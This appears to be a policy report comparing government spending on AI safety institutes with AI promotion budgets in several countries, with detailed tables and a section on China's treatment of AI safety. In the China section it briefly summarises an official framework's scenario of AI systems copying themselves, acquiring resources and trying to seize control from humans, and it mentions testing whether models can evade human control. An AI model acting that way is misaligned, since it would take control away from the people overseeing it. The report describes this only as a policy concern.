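In June 2026, Canada's government released a strategy called "AI for All", which promised C$50 million to expand the safety institute, the same amount it had promised in 2024. *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (Riehl, 2026) describes this as a top-up for an existing program, so it adds to the 2024 funding. The table compares the main amounts.

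| Purpose | Budget 2024 | Strategy of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | C$50 million | C$50 million more |
| Computing | C$2 billion | C$700 million more for the Compute Access Fund |
| AI adoption through regional agencies | C$200 million | C$500 million more |
| Whole package | C$2.4 billion | C$2.3 billion |

The institute received about 2 percent of each package. The government did not say how many years the second C$50 million covers. If it covers five, the institute's budget will double to about C$20 million a year while the two grants overlap.

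The strategy's other large items include a C$500 million fund to invest in growing technology companies and C$200 million for a program to improve health care with AI. It also provides C$130 million for turning AI research into products, according to McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. The C$130 million is more than twice the new safety funding.

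ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* presents safety mainly as a way to get more people to use AI. In the year to mid-2025, 12 percent of Canadian businesses used AI in their production, and the government wants 60 percent to do so by 2034. Half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, and Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries in a survey of trust in AI systems. ISED concludes that trust is a condition for adoption and "not a brake on innovation." The British government made nearly the same argument five months earlier, calling safe AI a precondition for growth.

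This argument gives a government that wants growth a reason to pay for safety, especially for measures the public can see, such as the strategy's "Canada Trusted AI" certificate for products and labels for AI-generated content. Testing whether an unreleased model can evade human control does less to reassure business owners who are hesitant to use AI. The strategy still covers such work, since the institute will carry out "transparent evaluations" of models and the government promises to work with frontier developers on cyber and national security threats. Another safety item, on fraud prevention and cyber defense, mostly involves using AI as a tool, so it belongs at least partly under promotion.

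Canada's AI strategy contained little on regulation. One early article was headlined *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (Ha, 2026), and Riehl also found few details on privacy or on how the government would regulate the AI industry. Carney said more information would follow within weeks.

#### A regulator for chatbots

The Canadian government proposed a new regulator that summer and funded it in the budget of 5 November 2026. The Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission is to receive C$176.3 million over five years, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa earmarks $176 million to establish online super regulator* (2026). It would set rules for social media and AI chatbots, order audits, and fine companies up to C$10 million or 3 percent of their global revenue, whichever is higher. It would also take over supervising privacy in the private sector,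 but Parliament has not yet passed the bill that would give it this role.

The commission's money is more than three times the institute's original budget, but only part of it is for AI safety. The budget does not separate safety work, such as stopping a chatbot from encouraging a teenager to self-harm, from other work, such as checking how a shop stores its customers' addresses. On a strict count, Canada has therefore promised C$100 million for AI safety since 2024, plus C$5.1 million for a commissioner whose law never passed. On the broadest count, the total is about C$280 million.

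Canada's November budget also did more to promote AI. The government plans to spend C$1 billion on AI in federal departments and services (Pringle, 2026, *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*) while it cuts the public service by 10 percent by 2029. It also proposed financial backing for 500 megawatts of computing capacity in Canada (NetNewsLedger, 2026, *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada's technology*).

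Much of Canada's money for promoting AI has not yet reached recipients. The Compute Access Fund, which helps companies with fewer than 500 employees pay for computing, opened in March 2025 with C$300 million and now has C$1 billion. By late November 2026, it had committed just over C$118 million to 89 companies, according to BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access* (2026). That is about 12 percent of the fund, but more than the total Canada has promised its safety institute.

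The fund's terms also suggest that Canada worries about relying on foreign computing providers, as well as about the race to build the best models. The government now pays up to 80 percent of a company's costs if the company buys computing from a Canadian-owned provider, up from 67 percent, and up to 50 percent if it buys from a foreign one. In the strategy, ISED warns against depending on platforms that a foreign government could restrict or withdraw.

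### Japan

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, the first of the six countries to open one. The government placed it inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, an existing public body, and several ministries take part in its work. The institute writes guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems, and works with foreign institutes on testing.

Nine months later, in November 2024, the government announced its largest promotion program, with more than ¥10 trillion of public support for chips and AI up to fiscal year 2030. The total includes loan guarantees and investments as well as subsidies, and much of it is for manufacturing advanced chips, so it doesn't measure Japanese AI spending. The ratio of the institute's budget to this total would mostly reflect the high cost of chip factories.

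Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act put the prime minister in charge of a new AI strategy headquarters and required the government to write a national plan. It also lets the government investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and advise companies, but it sets no fines. Companies are required only to try to cooperate with government policy.

Japan's cabinet adopted the AI Basic Plan in December 2025. The plan aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, but it also calls for a stronger safety institute. The institute had only about 30 staff at the time, and the government said it wanted to double that number and eventually approach the size of Britain's institute. This would expand evaluation under a law written to promote AI. The new posts are still only planned, and the institute will have to fill them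 with people who could earn more at a technology company.

### South Korea

South Korea opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2024 at ETRI, a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. A month later, the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which covers both AI safety and AI promotion and gives the safety institute a legal basis. Britain promised in January 2025 to give its own institute a legal basis but has not done so.

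The Act also requires the government to support AI research, training data, data centers and small companies. Developers of very large models must identify and reduce risks and monitor safety incidents, and companies that use AI in sensitive areas such as health care or hiring have extra duties. The government set the threshold for very large models at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same as in Biden's order.

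South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government decided not to impose fines for at least a year, to give companies time to adjust. The maximum fine is ₩30 million, or roughly $20,000, which a large developer could easily pay. The EU's maximum of at least €15 million is several hundred times higher. The Act may improve safety mainly by requiring companies to have procedures and giving officials the right to ask about them.

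Funding to promote AI then grew much faster than before. President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, wants South Korea to become one of the world's three leading AI powers. His government requested ₩10.1 trillion for AI in 2026, up from ₩3.3 trillion in 2025. Lee told the National Assembly that ₩2.6 trillion would pay for bringing AI into industry, daily life and public services, and ₩7.5 trillion for skilled workers and infrastructure.

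Those two headings don't show what the safety institute receives, so its share of funding may have fallen sharply even if its budget wasn't cut. South Korea therefore comes closest of the six countries to having promotion funding outgrow safety funding. But the sharp rise followed a change of government, and the safety law took effect on schedule, in the month the new budget year began.

### Singapore

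Singapore funded the core of its safety work before ChatGPT was released. In 2022, it put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University for research on technologies that make data and AI systems more trustworthy. In May 2024, it made the center its AI safety institute, which gave the British and American institutes a Singaporean partner without the cost of a new organization. The S$50 million therefore predates the Bletchley summit, and not all of it pays for testing frontier models.

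Singapore published its second national AI strategy in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit. It dealt mainly with computing power, skilled workers and the use of AI in the economy, and it also promised a trusted environment for AI. The February 2024 budget funded the strategy with more than S$1 billion over five years for computing, talent and industry, which almost any definition would class as promoting AI rather than making it safer. In January 2026, the government announced another program of more than S$1 billion, for public AI research up to 2030. The program covers responsible AI, more efficient models and training for researchers, but the total does not show how much is for safety.

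Singapore has relied more on voluntary tools than on law. AI Verify is free software that companies can use to test their systems against principles such as fairness and robustness. A bank might use it to check a loan model and show the results to its customers. Because the tool serves both safety and sales, its funding is hard to classify as one or the other.

### Australia

Australia had neither a large AI promotion program nor a safety institute in 2024, although it signed the Bletchley declaration and joined the international network of safety institutes. The May 2024 budget provided A$39.9 million over five years for the "safe and responsible" adoption of AI. Of this, A$21.6 million was for an advisory body and the National AI Centre, which helps businesses use AI. A further A$15.7 million was for policy work, and only A$2.6 million was specifically for national security risks from AI.

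In September 2024, the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight and record keeping. In August 2025, the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, argued that the government should pause this work until it had checked whether existing laws were enough. The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 largely followed that advice and relied on existing laws and regulators.

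A week before publishing the plan, the government announced A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute, to start work in early 2026. The institute is to test advanced models and help regulators respond to new risks. Australia thus dropped its proposal for general binding rules within days of creating a testing body. The net effect on safety depends on how likely those rules were to become law. The institute can find a dangerous flaw, but it can only ask the developer to fix it unless an existing law applies.

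The Australian plan added little new money for promoting AI. The government pointed to more than A$460 million for AI and related work, but it had already committed most of that funding. The new A$29.9 million for safety looks generous relative to the new promotion money, compared with the balance in Canada's two packages. Australia's institute also came nine months after the Paris summit, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a general retreat from safety after that summit.

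### India

In March 2024, India's cabinet approved ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. The mission has seven parts, including "Safe and Trusted AI".

| Part of the IndiaAI Mission | ₹ crore |
|---|---|
| Computing | 4,563 |
| Innovation center for developing Indian models | 1,971 |
| Finance for start-ups | 1,943 |
| Skills | 883 |
| Applications | 689 |
| Datasets | 200 |
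| Safe and Trusted AI | 20 |

The remaining ₹103 crore or so is mainly for running the mission. Safety receives 0.2 percent of the total budget, about $2.5 million over five years, which is less than the American evaluation center may spend in four months. Lower wages make the sum go further in India, but not nearly far enough to close the gap. The cabinet set this amount with the rest of the budget, eleven months before the Paris summit, so a later turn against safety can't explain why it is so small.

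India's first AI safety projects covered topics such as reducing bias, explaining a system's decisions and auditing algorithms. In January 2025, the government also announced an AI safety institute, organized as a network of universities and other partners. This kept costs down, but a network has fewer full-time staff to examine a new model at short notice.

The mission also spent much less on promotion than planned in its early stages. The government budgeted ₹552 crore for 2024–25 and later revised this to ₹173 crore. For 2025–26 it budgeted ₹2,000 crore. The computing program still exceeded its original target of 10,000 advanced processors, reaching more than 38,000 by late 2025, partly because the government pays companies to make their own processors available at a subsidized price.

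India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 recommended no separate AI law. One of their principles is "innovation over restraint", meaning that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should take priority over caution. The guidelines also gave the safety institute a role in testing and research, and proposed a national database of AI incidents. They included no new budget, so the institute would have less money for each task if its funding stayed at ₹20 crore.

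### Safety bodies beside promotion, with exceptions

Governments that increased AI spending often created safety bodies in the same years.

| Country | Safety body | Nearest large promotion measure | Same package? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Funded April 2024, opened November 2024 | C$2.4 billion, April 2024 | Yes |
| Japan | February 2024 | ¥10 trillion for chips and AI, November 2024 | No |
| South Korea | November 2024 | AI Basic Act, December 2024 | Same law, separate budgets |
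| Singapore | May 2024, at a center funded in 2022 | S$1 billion, February 2024 | No |
| Australia | November 2025 | National AI Plan, December 2025 | Yes, but with little new promotion |
| India | January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, March 2024 | Safety funding yes, institute later |

Canada fits the pattern best, since it funded both in 2024 and added funding to both in 2026. In Japan and Singapore, the two happened close together but came from separate decisions. The Bletchley and Seoul summits may have influenced the timing as much as national strategies did, because a government that wanted to take part in joint testing needed someone to send. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Australia joined the network without an institute, and India created an institute without being one of the network's ten members.

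Officials in Canada and India gave safety a small share of the money when they first divided each package. The crowding-out claim tends to combine this with a different idea, that safety lost an established share as competition grew. In Canada, the amount for safety rose when the government next published a strategy.

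## Did China add or drop safety as competition with the United States grew?

China wrote more about AI safety as its competition with the United States grew. In 2023, its rules dealt mainly with what chatbots could tell the public. By 2025, official guidance also covered weapons and AI systems that escape human control, and the 2026 five-year plan called for risk warnings and emergency response. But most of these documents place no duties on companies, and China's AI safety association had no visible budget of its own in mid-2025.

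China is an important test of the crowding-out claim because it is the rival American officials name when they call for faster AI development. China's leaders, in turn, were acutely concerned about falling further behind the United States and were pushing hard to catch up, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank.

### Three meanings of one word

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so translators have to choose between them. For example, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is a national standard for chatbots and similar services, issued by China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration. Its official English title uses "security", but the Georgetown University research center that translated it preferred "safety" because the standard is mostly about preventing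 accidents and unforeseen problems.

In AI policy, *anquan* can mean controlling political content, preventing criminals or terrorists from misusing AI, or keeping AI under human control. Only the last two were on the agenda of the Bletchley summit. A rule that stops a chatbot from criticizing the Communist Party is a safety provision only if one accepts the Party's view that such criticism is harmful.

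| Date | Document | Whom it commits | What *anquan* mainly covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Generative AI measures | Companies serving the public | Political content, with some rules on discrimination and privacy |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Nobody | Misuse and human control, in general terms |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Party and government bodies | Not specified |
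| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework | Nobody | Content, misuse and loss of control, plus foreign export restrictions |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Nobody | Risk testing and misuse, in general terms |
| August 2025 | "AI Plus" plan | Government bodies | Reliability of AI systems and monitoring of risks |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Nobody | Content, misuse and loss of control, with more detail on the last two |
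| March 2026 | Five-year plan | Government bodies | Data abuse, deepfakes and privacy, with political security in a separate chapter |

### Binding rules for chatbots

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require companies to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and to keep their services from producing banned content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. Companies must also prevent discrimination, protect personal information and guard against addiction among children. Regulators can order a company to correct violations and can suspend its service.

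The government had weakened these rules before they took effect. A draft from April 2023 would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. The final version limits this duty to services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, according to the Library of Congress (2023). It also gives development and security equal weight. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), Singer, Elmgren and Guest link the more lenient approach to the Party's desire to revive economic growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns. The change came before the Bletchley summit, and their explanation for it is domestic.

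The measures don't apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without doing the assessment. The EU's AI Act is stricter about internal use of the most capable models.

The national standard, in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks that regulators want companies to test for, in five groups. The first group covers eight kinds of content that violate socialist core values, from separatism to pornography, and the second covers nine kinds of discrimination. The other three cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in fields such as medicine and finance.

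At least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The recommended test uses a bank of at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups. Testers also need at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system and history, so a model should not pass by avoiding politics.

None of the 31 risks is loss of control, and none specifically covers help with making weapons. A model could do well on this test without anyone checking whether it can help someone grow a dangerous virus. The Georgetown center also considers it unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter requirements, given the "cutthroat competition" and rapid model updates in the Chinese industry. That competition is between companies, and it can weaken safety even without a race between states.

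### Safety reaches the Party leadership

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a few weeks before the Bletchley summit. It called for people to keep control of AI and for testing based on a system's level of risk. It also opposed attempts to hold back other countries' AI development, an evident reference to American restrictions on technology exports. The initiative was a diplomatic proposal and placed no duties on Chinese developers.

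The Chinese Communist Party made AI safety a domestic political task at the Third Plenum, a meeting of its Central Committee in July 2024. The decision adopted there, *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (CPC Central Committee, 2024), calls for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The China Media Project (2024), which studies Chinese media and politics, concluded that AI safety had moved rapidly up the Party's agenda.

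The Party did not specify in the decision which dangers it had in mind. The sentence on AI safety is in a section on public security, alongside disaster relief, workplace accidents, food safety and biosecurity. Generative AI appears separately, in a section on managing the internet and online public opinion. This separation suggests that the Party wanted AI safety oversight to cover more than censorship, but it doesn't prove that the Party had loss of control in mind. Singer and colleagues report that an official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior provincial official went further in the *People's Daily*, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large models controllable.

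### The two safety frameworks

In September 2024, TC260, a committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a much more specific list of dangers. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) warns that AI could help people without expertise build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also describes a future in which AI systems copy themselves, acquire resources and try to seize control from humans. Its proposed measures include removing sensitive information about weapons from training data and tracing what customers use AI systems for.

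The same list includes threats to "ideological security" as well as foreign export restrictions that could interrupt China's supply of chips and software. By that definition, building a domestic chip industry is a safety measure. The number of safety provisions in Chinese documents could therefore rise partly because China was responding to competition with the United States.

Framework 2.0 followed in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer, also of the Carnegie Endowment, found that it gave more attention to catastrophic risks (*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025). The framework warns that terrorists could use AI systems to gain knowledge about weapons, and it proposes "circuit breakers" that would let people stop a system in an extreme situation. An English passage published by CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University, refers to uncontrolled risks that could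 "threaten the survival and development of humanity", which is hard to read as a euphemism for censorship.

The second framework also deals with open models, one of the Chinese industry's main strengths. In February 2025, the former deputy foreign minister Fu Ying argued that the transparency of open models made problems easier to detect, though she acknowledged that they might be more vulnerable to misuse. Seven months later, the framework warned that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. Its remedy is weak, since it only recommends better assessment of flaws that spread from one model to others, but it does acknowledge a danger in a product that helps China compete.

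Neither framework is binding, but the first led to binding rules. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft plan for the technical standards to carry it out, and by autumn, standards for labeling AI-generated content were in effect. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, the committee invited organizations to help write a standard that would grade AI risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would.

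### Safety in the growth plans

China's leaders continued to raise AI safety after a Chinese company's success in the competition. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a reasoning model that alarmed governments and investors abroad. In April, the Politburo, a committee of the most senior Party leaders, held its second collective study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

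The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai in July 2025, proposed international cooperation on testing AI systems and sharing information about threats. It did not bind other governments or Chinese companies. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 told government bodies to spread AI through the economy and public services, and set a target of more than 70 percent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Safety was a smaller part of the plan and mainly concerned unreliable or discriminatory systems, along with the monitoring and emergency measures the Politburo had discussed.

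China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, adopted in March 2026, carries more political weight because officials use such plans to set budgets and priorities. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, has two chapters on computing power, algorithms, data and the wider use of AI. In a third chapter, on regulation, the government promises to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments and to manage risks throughout an AI system's life, in much the same language as the Politburo summary.

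*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (AI Safety in China, 2026), an analysis by the Beijing organization Concordia AI, found much more on safety in the new plan than in the previous one, which referred only briefly to safety technology. But the new plan's only concrete examples of risks are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. It does not name biological weapons or loss of control, although the frameworks had covered both. Its chapter on national security puts political security first, including the security of the state's power and ideology.

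Promotion of AI also became more prominent. The plan calls for exploring ways to develop general AI and studying how to build extremely large computing clusters. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), it promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI and other technologies. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), however, found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country with such successful developers. Concordia AI's analysis fits the text better, since the plan covers both promotion and safety in more detail than the previous one did.

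Legislation has moved more slowly. China added language on AI safety to its Cybersecurity Law in 2025, and in March 2026 the justice minister promised faster work on AI legislation. But *AI Safety in China* reported no sign that a comprehensive AI law was imminent and predicted further additions to existing laws.

### A safety association without its own budget

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. The association is a network of universities, research institutes and other bodies. It described its task as representing China in dialogue and cooperation with similar bodies abroad, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* At the launch, Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, presented it as a way to combine China's expertise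 in AI development and safety, AI Safety in China reported.

The association differs from a funded state institute in several ways:

| | Britain's AI Security Institute | China AI Safety and Development Association, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Part of a government department | Network of existing institutions, with unclear ties to the government |
| Main work | Testing models and research | Representing China abroad and advising the government |
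| Staff | More than 100 technical staff by March 2026 | No separate staff visible |
| Money | £66 million originally budgeted for 2025–26 | No separate budget visible |

Singer and colleagues also found that the association's website existed only in English. The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. This suggests that the association was meant mainly for a foreign audience. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the association used an AI conference in Shanghai in summer 2025 to meet foreign counterparts, and describes obstacles to its influence.

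Several members of the association test models themselves, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Some tests check for content that the government considers damaging to China's image. Others check whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. The association could therefore matter by giving its members more influence, even if it never tests a model itself.

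China's leading figures also seem worried about AI for reasons unrelated to diplomacy. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that humanity would be "eliminated" if it did nothing about AI's dangers. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed voluntary safety commitments that an industry alliance drew up under the industry ministry's guidance. These resemble the promises developers made in Seoul, and both depend on companies keeping their word.

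Competition has made it harder for the association to work with Americans. The United States has placed the Beijing Academy on a trade blacklist, and members of Congress have proposed limits on AI research with China. American officials fear that technical cooperation could improve China's dangerous capabilities. China remains outside the international network of institutes.

### What the money can show

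State support for Chinese AI companies is large. In January 2025, state-backed investors set up a national AI investment fund with about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion). The fund buys stakes in companies and may recover its money, so it isn't comparable with a research grant or an institute's yearly budget. Local governments also have their own funds. A more widely quoted figure, 10 trillion yuan by 2030, is the output that the state planning commission expects from AI-related industries, not public spending.

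The policy documents contain no comparable total for safety. The five-year plan's chapters on AI include no budget for either promotion or safety, and the association's members pay for their own tests. China does spend money on safety, since state laboratories employ people to evaluate models. But the association's budget is unknown, so dividing it by the investment fund would not give a meaningful safety share. The available amounts cannot show whether safety funding rose or fell as competition grew.

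### Real concern, or diplomacy and control?

One reading is that China took safety seriously while competing. The best evidence is Framework 2.0, because it mostly addressed people inside China. The authorities released it during a national cybersecurity event, not at the United Nations meetings a week later, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei helped write it. It also gave officials material for technical standards. China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, reported that a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new focus on human control a "major leap".

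The other reading is that the documents serve diplomacy and political control. The association fits the diplomatic explanation well, and the Global AI Governance Initiative let China criticize American technology restrictions while appearing responsible. Even Framework 2.0 had an official English version, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* quotes the regulator's hope that the framework would advance international cooperation. Political control best explains the 2023 measures and the chatbot standard. Sheehan and Singer consider control of sensitive content the main reason for China's binding AI rules up to late 2025.

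Both readings are partly right, because they explain different documents. The Party wants to control what citizens read, and it also has good reason to fear an AI system that nobody controls. Still, China has committed much more firmly to controlling content than to preventing catastrophic risks. A company can lose its service for ignoring the content rules, but the frameworks' advice on weapons or circuit breakers is voluntary unless a regulator has turned it into a binding standard.

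The passages on catastrophic risks grew after DeepSeek's success, which is strong evidence that competition doesn't necessarily push safety out of government policy. It is much weaker evidence that China would accept slower progress for the sake of safety. Writing a nonbinding framework puts a country at almost no disadvantage in a race, and Sheehan and Singer conclude that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

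## Did safety's share of public AI money fall across countries?

The available figures don't show a general fall in safety's share of public AI money. The share rose slightly in Britain, barely moved in Canada and Australia, and dipped at the American agency that tests AI models. It probably fell in South Korea. But these results depend heavily on which spending is counted. Leaving out the computing projects that the British government shelved in 2024 turns Britain's small rise into a large fall.

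### The shares

In the June 2025 Spending Review, HM Treasury listed £240 million for the AI Security Institute as part of the "over £2 billion" for the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Other official descriptions don't make clear whether the larger sum includes the smaller one, but the Treasury's does. The safety share is therefore about 12 percent (240 ÷ 2,000).

For 2023, the closest equivalent is the £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce. It came on top of about £900 million for computing, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. That gives safety a share of 100 ÷ (100 + 900), or about 10 percent. Counting the whole Taskforce as safety is generous, because the government first planned to spend the money on "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement" and only later focused the group on risk.

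The table applies the same method elsewhere, with safety limited to evaluation bodies and their direct equivalents.

| Country | Program | Safety money | All AI money | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, early | Taskforce and computing, April 2023 | £100m | £1bn | At most 10% |
| Britain, late | Action Plan money, June 2025 | £240m | £2bn | 12% |
| Canada, early | AI package, April 2024 | C$50m | C$2.4bn | 2.1% |
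| Canada, late | AI strategy, June 2026 | C$50m | C$2.3bn | 2.2% |
| United States, early | NIST's AI budget, 2025 | Up to $10m | $51m | At most 20% |
| United States, late | NIST's AI budget, 2026 | Up to $10m | $56m | At most 18% |
| Australia, early | Responsible AI measures, May 2024 | A$2.6m | A$39.9m | 6.5% |
| Australia, late | Institute and existing AI programs, late 2025 | A$29.9m | About A$490m | 6% |
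| EU, early | AI Office and generative AI package, 2024 | €46.5m | About €4bn | About 1% |
| EU, late | Evaluation contracts, computing and generative AI, 2025 | €9.1m, without staff | €10.7bn | About 0.1% |
| Singapore, early | Digital Trust Centre, 2022, and AI strategy, 2024 | S$50m | S$1.05bn | About 5% |
| Singapore, late | Public AI research, January 2026 | No separate figure | Over S$1bn | Unknown |
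| India, early | IndiaAI Mission, March 2024 | ₹20 crore | ₹10,372 crore | 0.2% |
| India, late | Governance guidelines, November 2025 | No new money | No new money | – |
| South Korea, early | AI budget, 2025 | No separate figure | ₩3.3tn | Unknown |
| South Korea, late | AI budget request, 2026 | No separate figure | ₩10.1tn | Unknown |

Canada has the best matched pair, since both rows describe a national package with an amount for the same institute. Even there, the result depends on the dates compared. The 2025 budget had C$925.6 million for AI infrastructure and no new money for the institute, so a comparison ending in 2025 would show a drop from 2 percent to zero.

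The American rows cover only NIST, whose share looks so high because it does little of the promotion that dominates the other totals. The dip from 20 to 18 percent disappears if one uses the $11 million that NIST reports as the center's base instead of the $10 million ceiling. For 2027, the Trump administration requested $27 million of $73 million, or 37 percent. Adding the $655.2 million requested for AI research at the National Science Foundation to the total would reduce that share to under 4 percent, although some of the foundation's research may concern safety.

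In Australia, safety's share of public AI money hardly changed, while the amount for safety rose more than elevenfold. But the first share is calculated from the total for a small responsible AI program, and the second from a total that includes most of what the government was already spending on AI.

The European fall from about 1 percent to 0.1 percent comes mostly from measuring different things. The early figure is based on start-up money for the whole AI Office, which also promotes AI, while the later one includes only outside contracts. The early total also includes some private investment.

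South Korea doesn't publish a separate amount for its safety institute, but the government's total AI funding tripled in one year. Safety's share must have fallen unless safety funding also tripled, and nothing suggests that it did. Japan and China publish too little about safety spending to support even this rough inference.

### Cancelled projects

Safety's early share of Britain's public AI money depends heavily on which computing projects one includes. In November 2023, the government added £500 million for AI computing over two years, according to its *Science, Innovation and Technology backed in Chancellor’s 2023 Autumn Statement*. The Treasury put planned investment in computing at more than £1.5 billion, Times Higher Education's *Autumn statement* reported. Nine months later, the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of that investment. The remaining £300 million had already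 gone to the AI Research Resource, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*.

The later share has a similar problem, because HM Treasury lists up to £750 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer separately from the £2 billion. A minister did the same in a July 2025 answer published by Parallel Parliament.

| What the total includes | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
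| The main announcement only | £100m of £1bn: 10% | £240m of £2bn: 12% |
| All the computing money promised that year | £100m of £1.6bn: 6% | £240m of £2.75bn: 9% |
| The same, without the projects shelved in 2024 | £100m of £400m: 25% | £240m of £2.75bn: 9% |

The first two versions show a modest rise and the last a steep fall. Which is right depends on whether the comparison is of priorities or spending. The shelved projects belong in a comparison of priorities, because the promises of 2023 are good evidence of what ministers wanted at the time. A comparison of spending should leave them out, because the supercomputer was never bought, although Edinburgh University had already spent £31 million on a building for it. The Conservatives disputed Labour's claim that the projects had no funding and said that the department had been heading for an underspend, according to BBC News' *Government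 shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*.

The same caution applies to the later promises. If a future government shelves the Edinburgh machine again, the 2025 share will go back up to 12 percent even if nothing changes at the institute.

### Cyber defense and biosecurity

A broader definition of safety changes the British figures only slightly for 2025 but greatly for 2026. The broad count below adds three smaller funds from DSIT's progress report, for AI assurance and for regulators, totaling £23.5 million. It also adds the October 2026 cyber defense and biosecurity programs.

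| British program | Narrow: the institute only | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Action Plan money, 2025 | £240m: 12% | £264m: 13% |
| AI measures of October 2026 | £120m of £621m: 19% | £415m of £621m: 67% |
| Both together | £360m: 14% | £679m: 26% |

So safety's share of the two programs together is either about 14 or about 25 percent. Adding the £1.1 billion hardware plan of June 2026, and counting its supercomputer only once, would lower those shares to about 10 and 18 percent. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords that the plan includes up to £400 million to buy new types of chips.

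The narrow figure is the better guide to whether the government pays for testing AI models. The broad figure measures how much it spends on dangers that AI may worsen. That 26 percent isn't fairly comparable with the 10 percent for 2023, because the 2023 total leaves out whatever Britain was then spending on cyber defense and biosecurity. Using the broader definition only for the later year would exaggerate any increase in safety's share.

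Even the narrow count includes some security spending, because part of the institute's £240 million pays for research on cyber misuse.

### Private pledges and yearly figures

Including private pledges in total AI funding can make safety's share of public money look much smaller than it is. The EU's €9.1 million of evaluation contracts equals 0.08 percent of the €10.7 billion for computing and generative AI, but less than 0.005 percent of the €200 billion announced in Paris. Most of the €200 billion is private money, so the second percentage should not be used to compare public budgets.

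Company contributions can also inflate the safety figures. The UK government says Amazon Web Services gives cloud computing credits to researchers in Britain's Alignment Project. The AI Biosecurity Lab may receive twice as much in company credits as in public money.

Comparing amounts requires dividing multi-year totals by year, but it is easy to use the wrong number of years. The Spending Review set day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four. The institute's £240 million covers four years, or £60 million a year, a figure DSIT's yearly plans confirm. That is a cut from the £66 million it had. Dividing by three would give £80 million a year and wrongly suggest growth.

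The yearly share is the same as the total share if both sums cover the same period. Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion runs for four years, so the yearly share is £60 million of £500 million, again 12 percent. The yearly share for 2023 is harder to calculate because the government gave no period for the Taskforce's £100 million and called the £900 million for computing "multi-year". If the £100 million was for two years and the £900 million for four, the yearly share would be £50 million of £275 million, or 18 percent, and Britain's share would have fallen by a third by 2025. These periods are assumptions, but they are no less plausible than assuming that both sums covered the same years.

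### Earlier tallies

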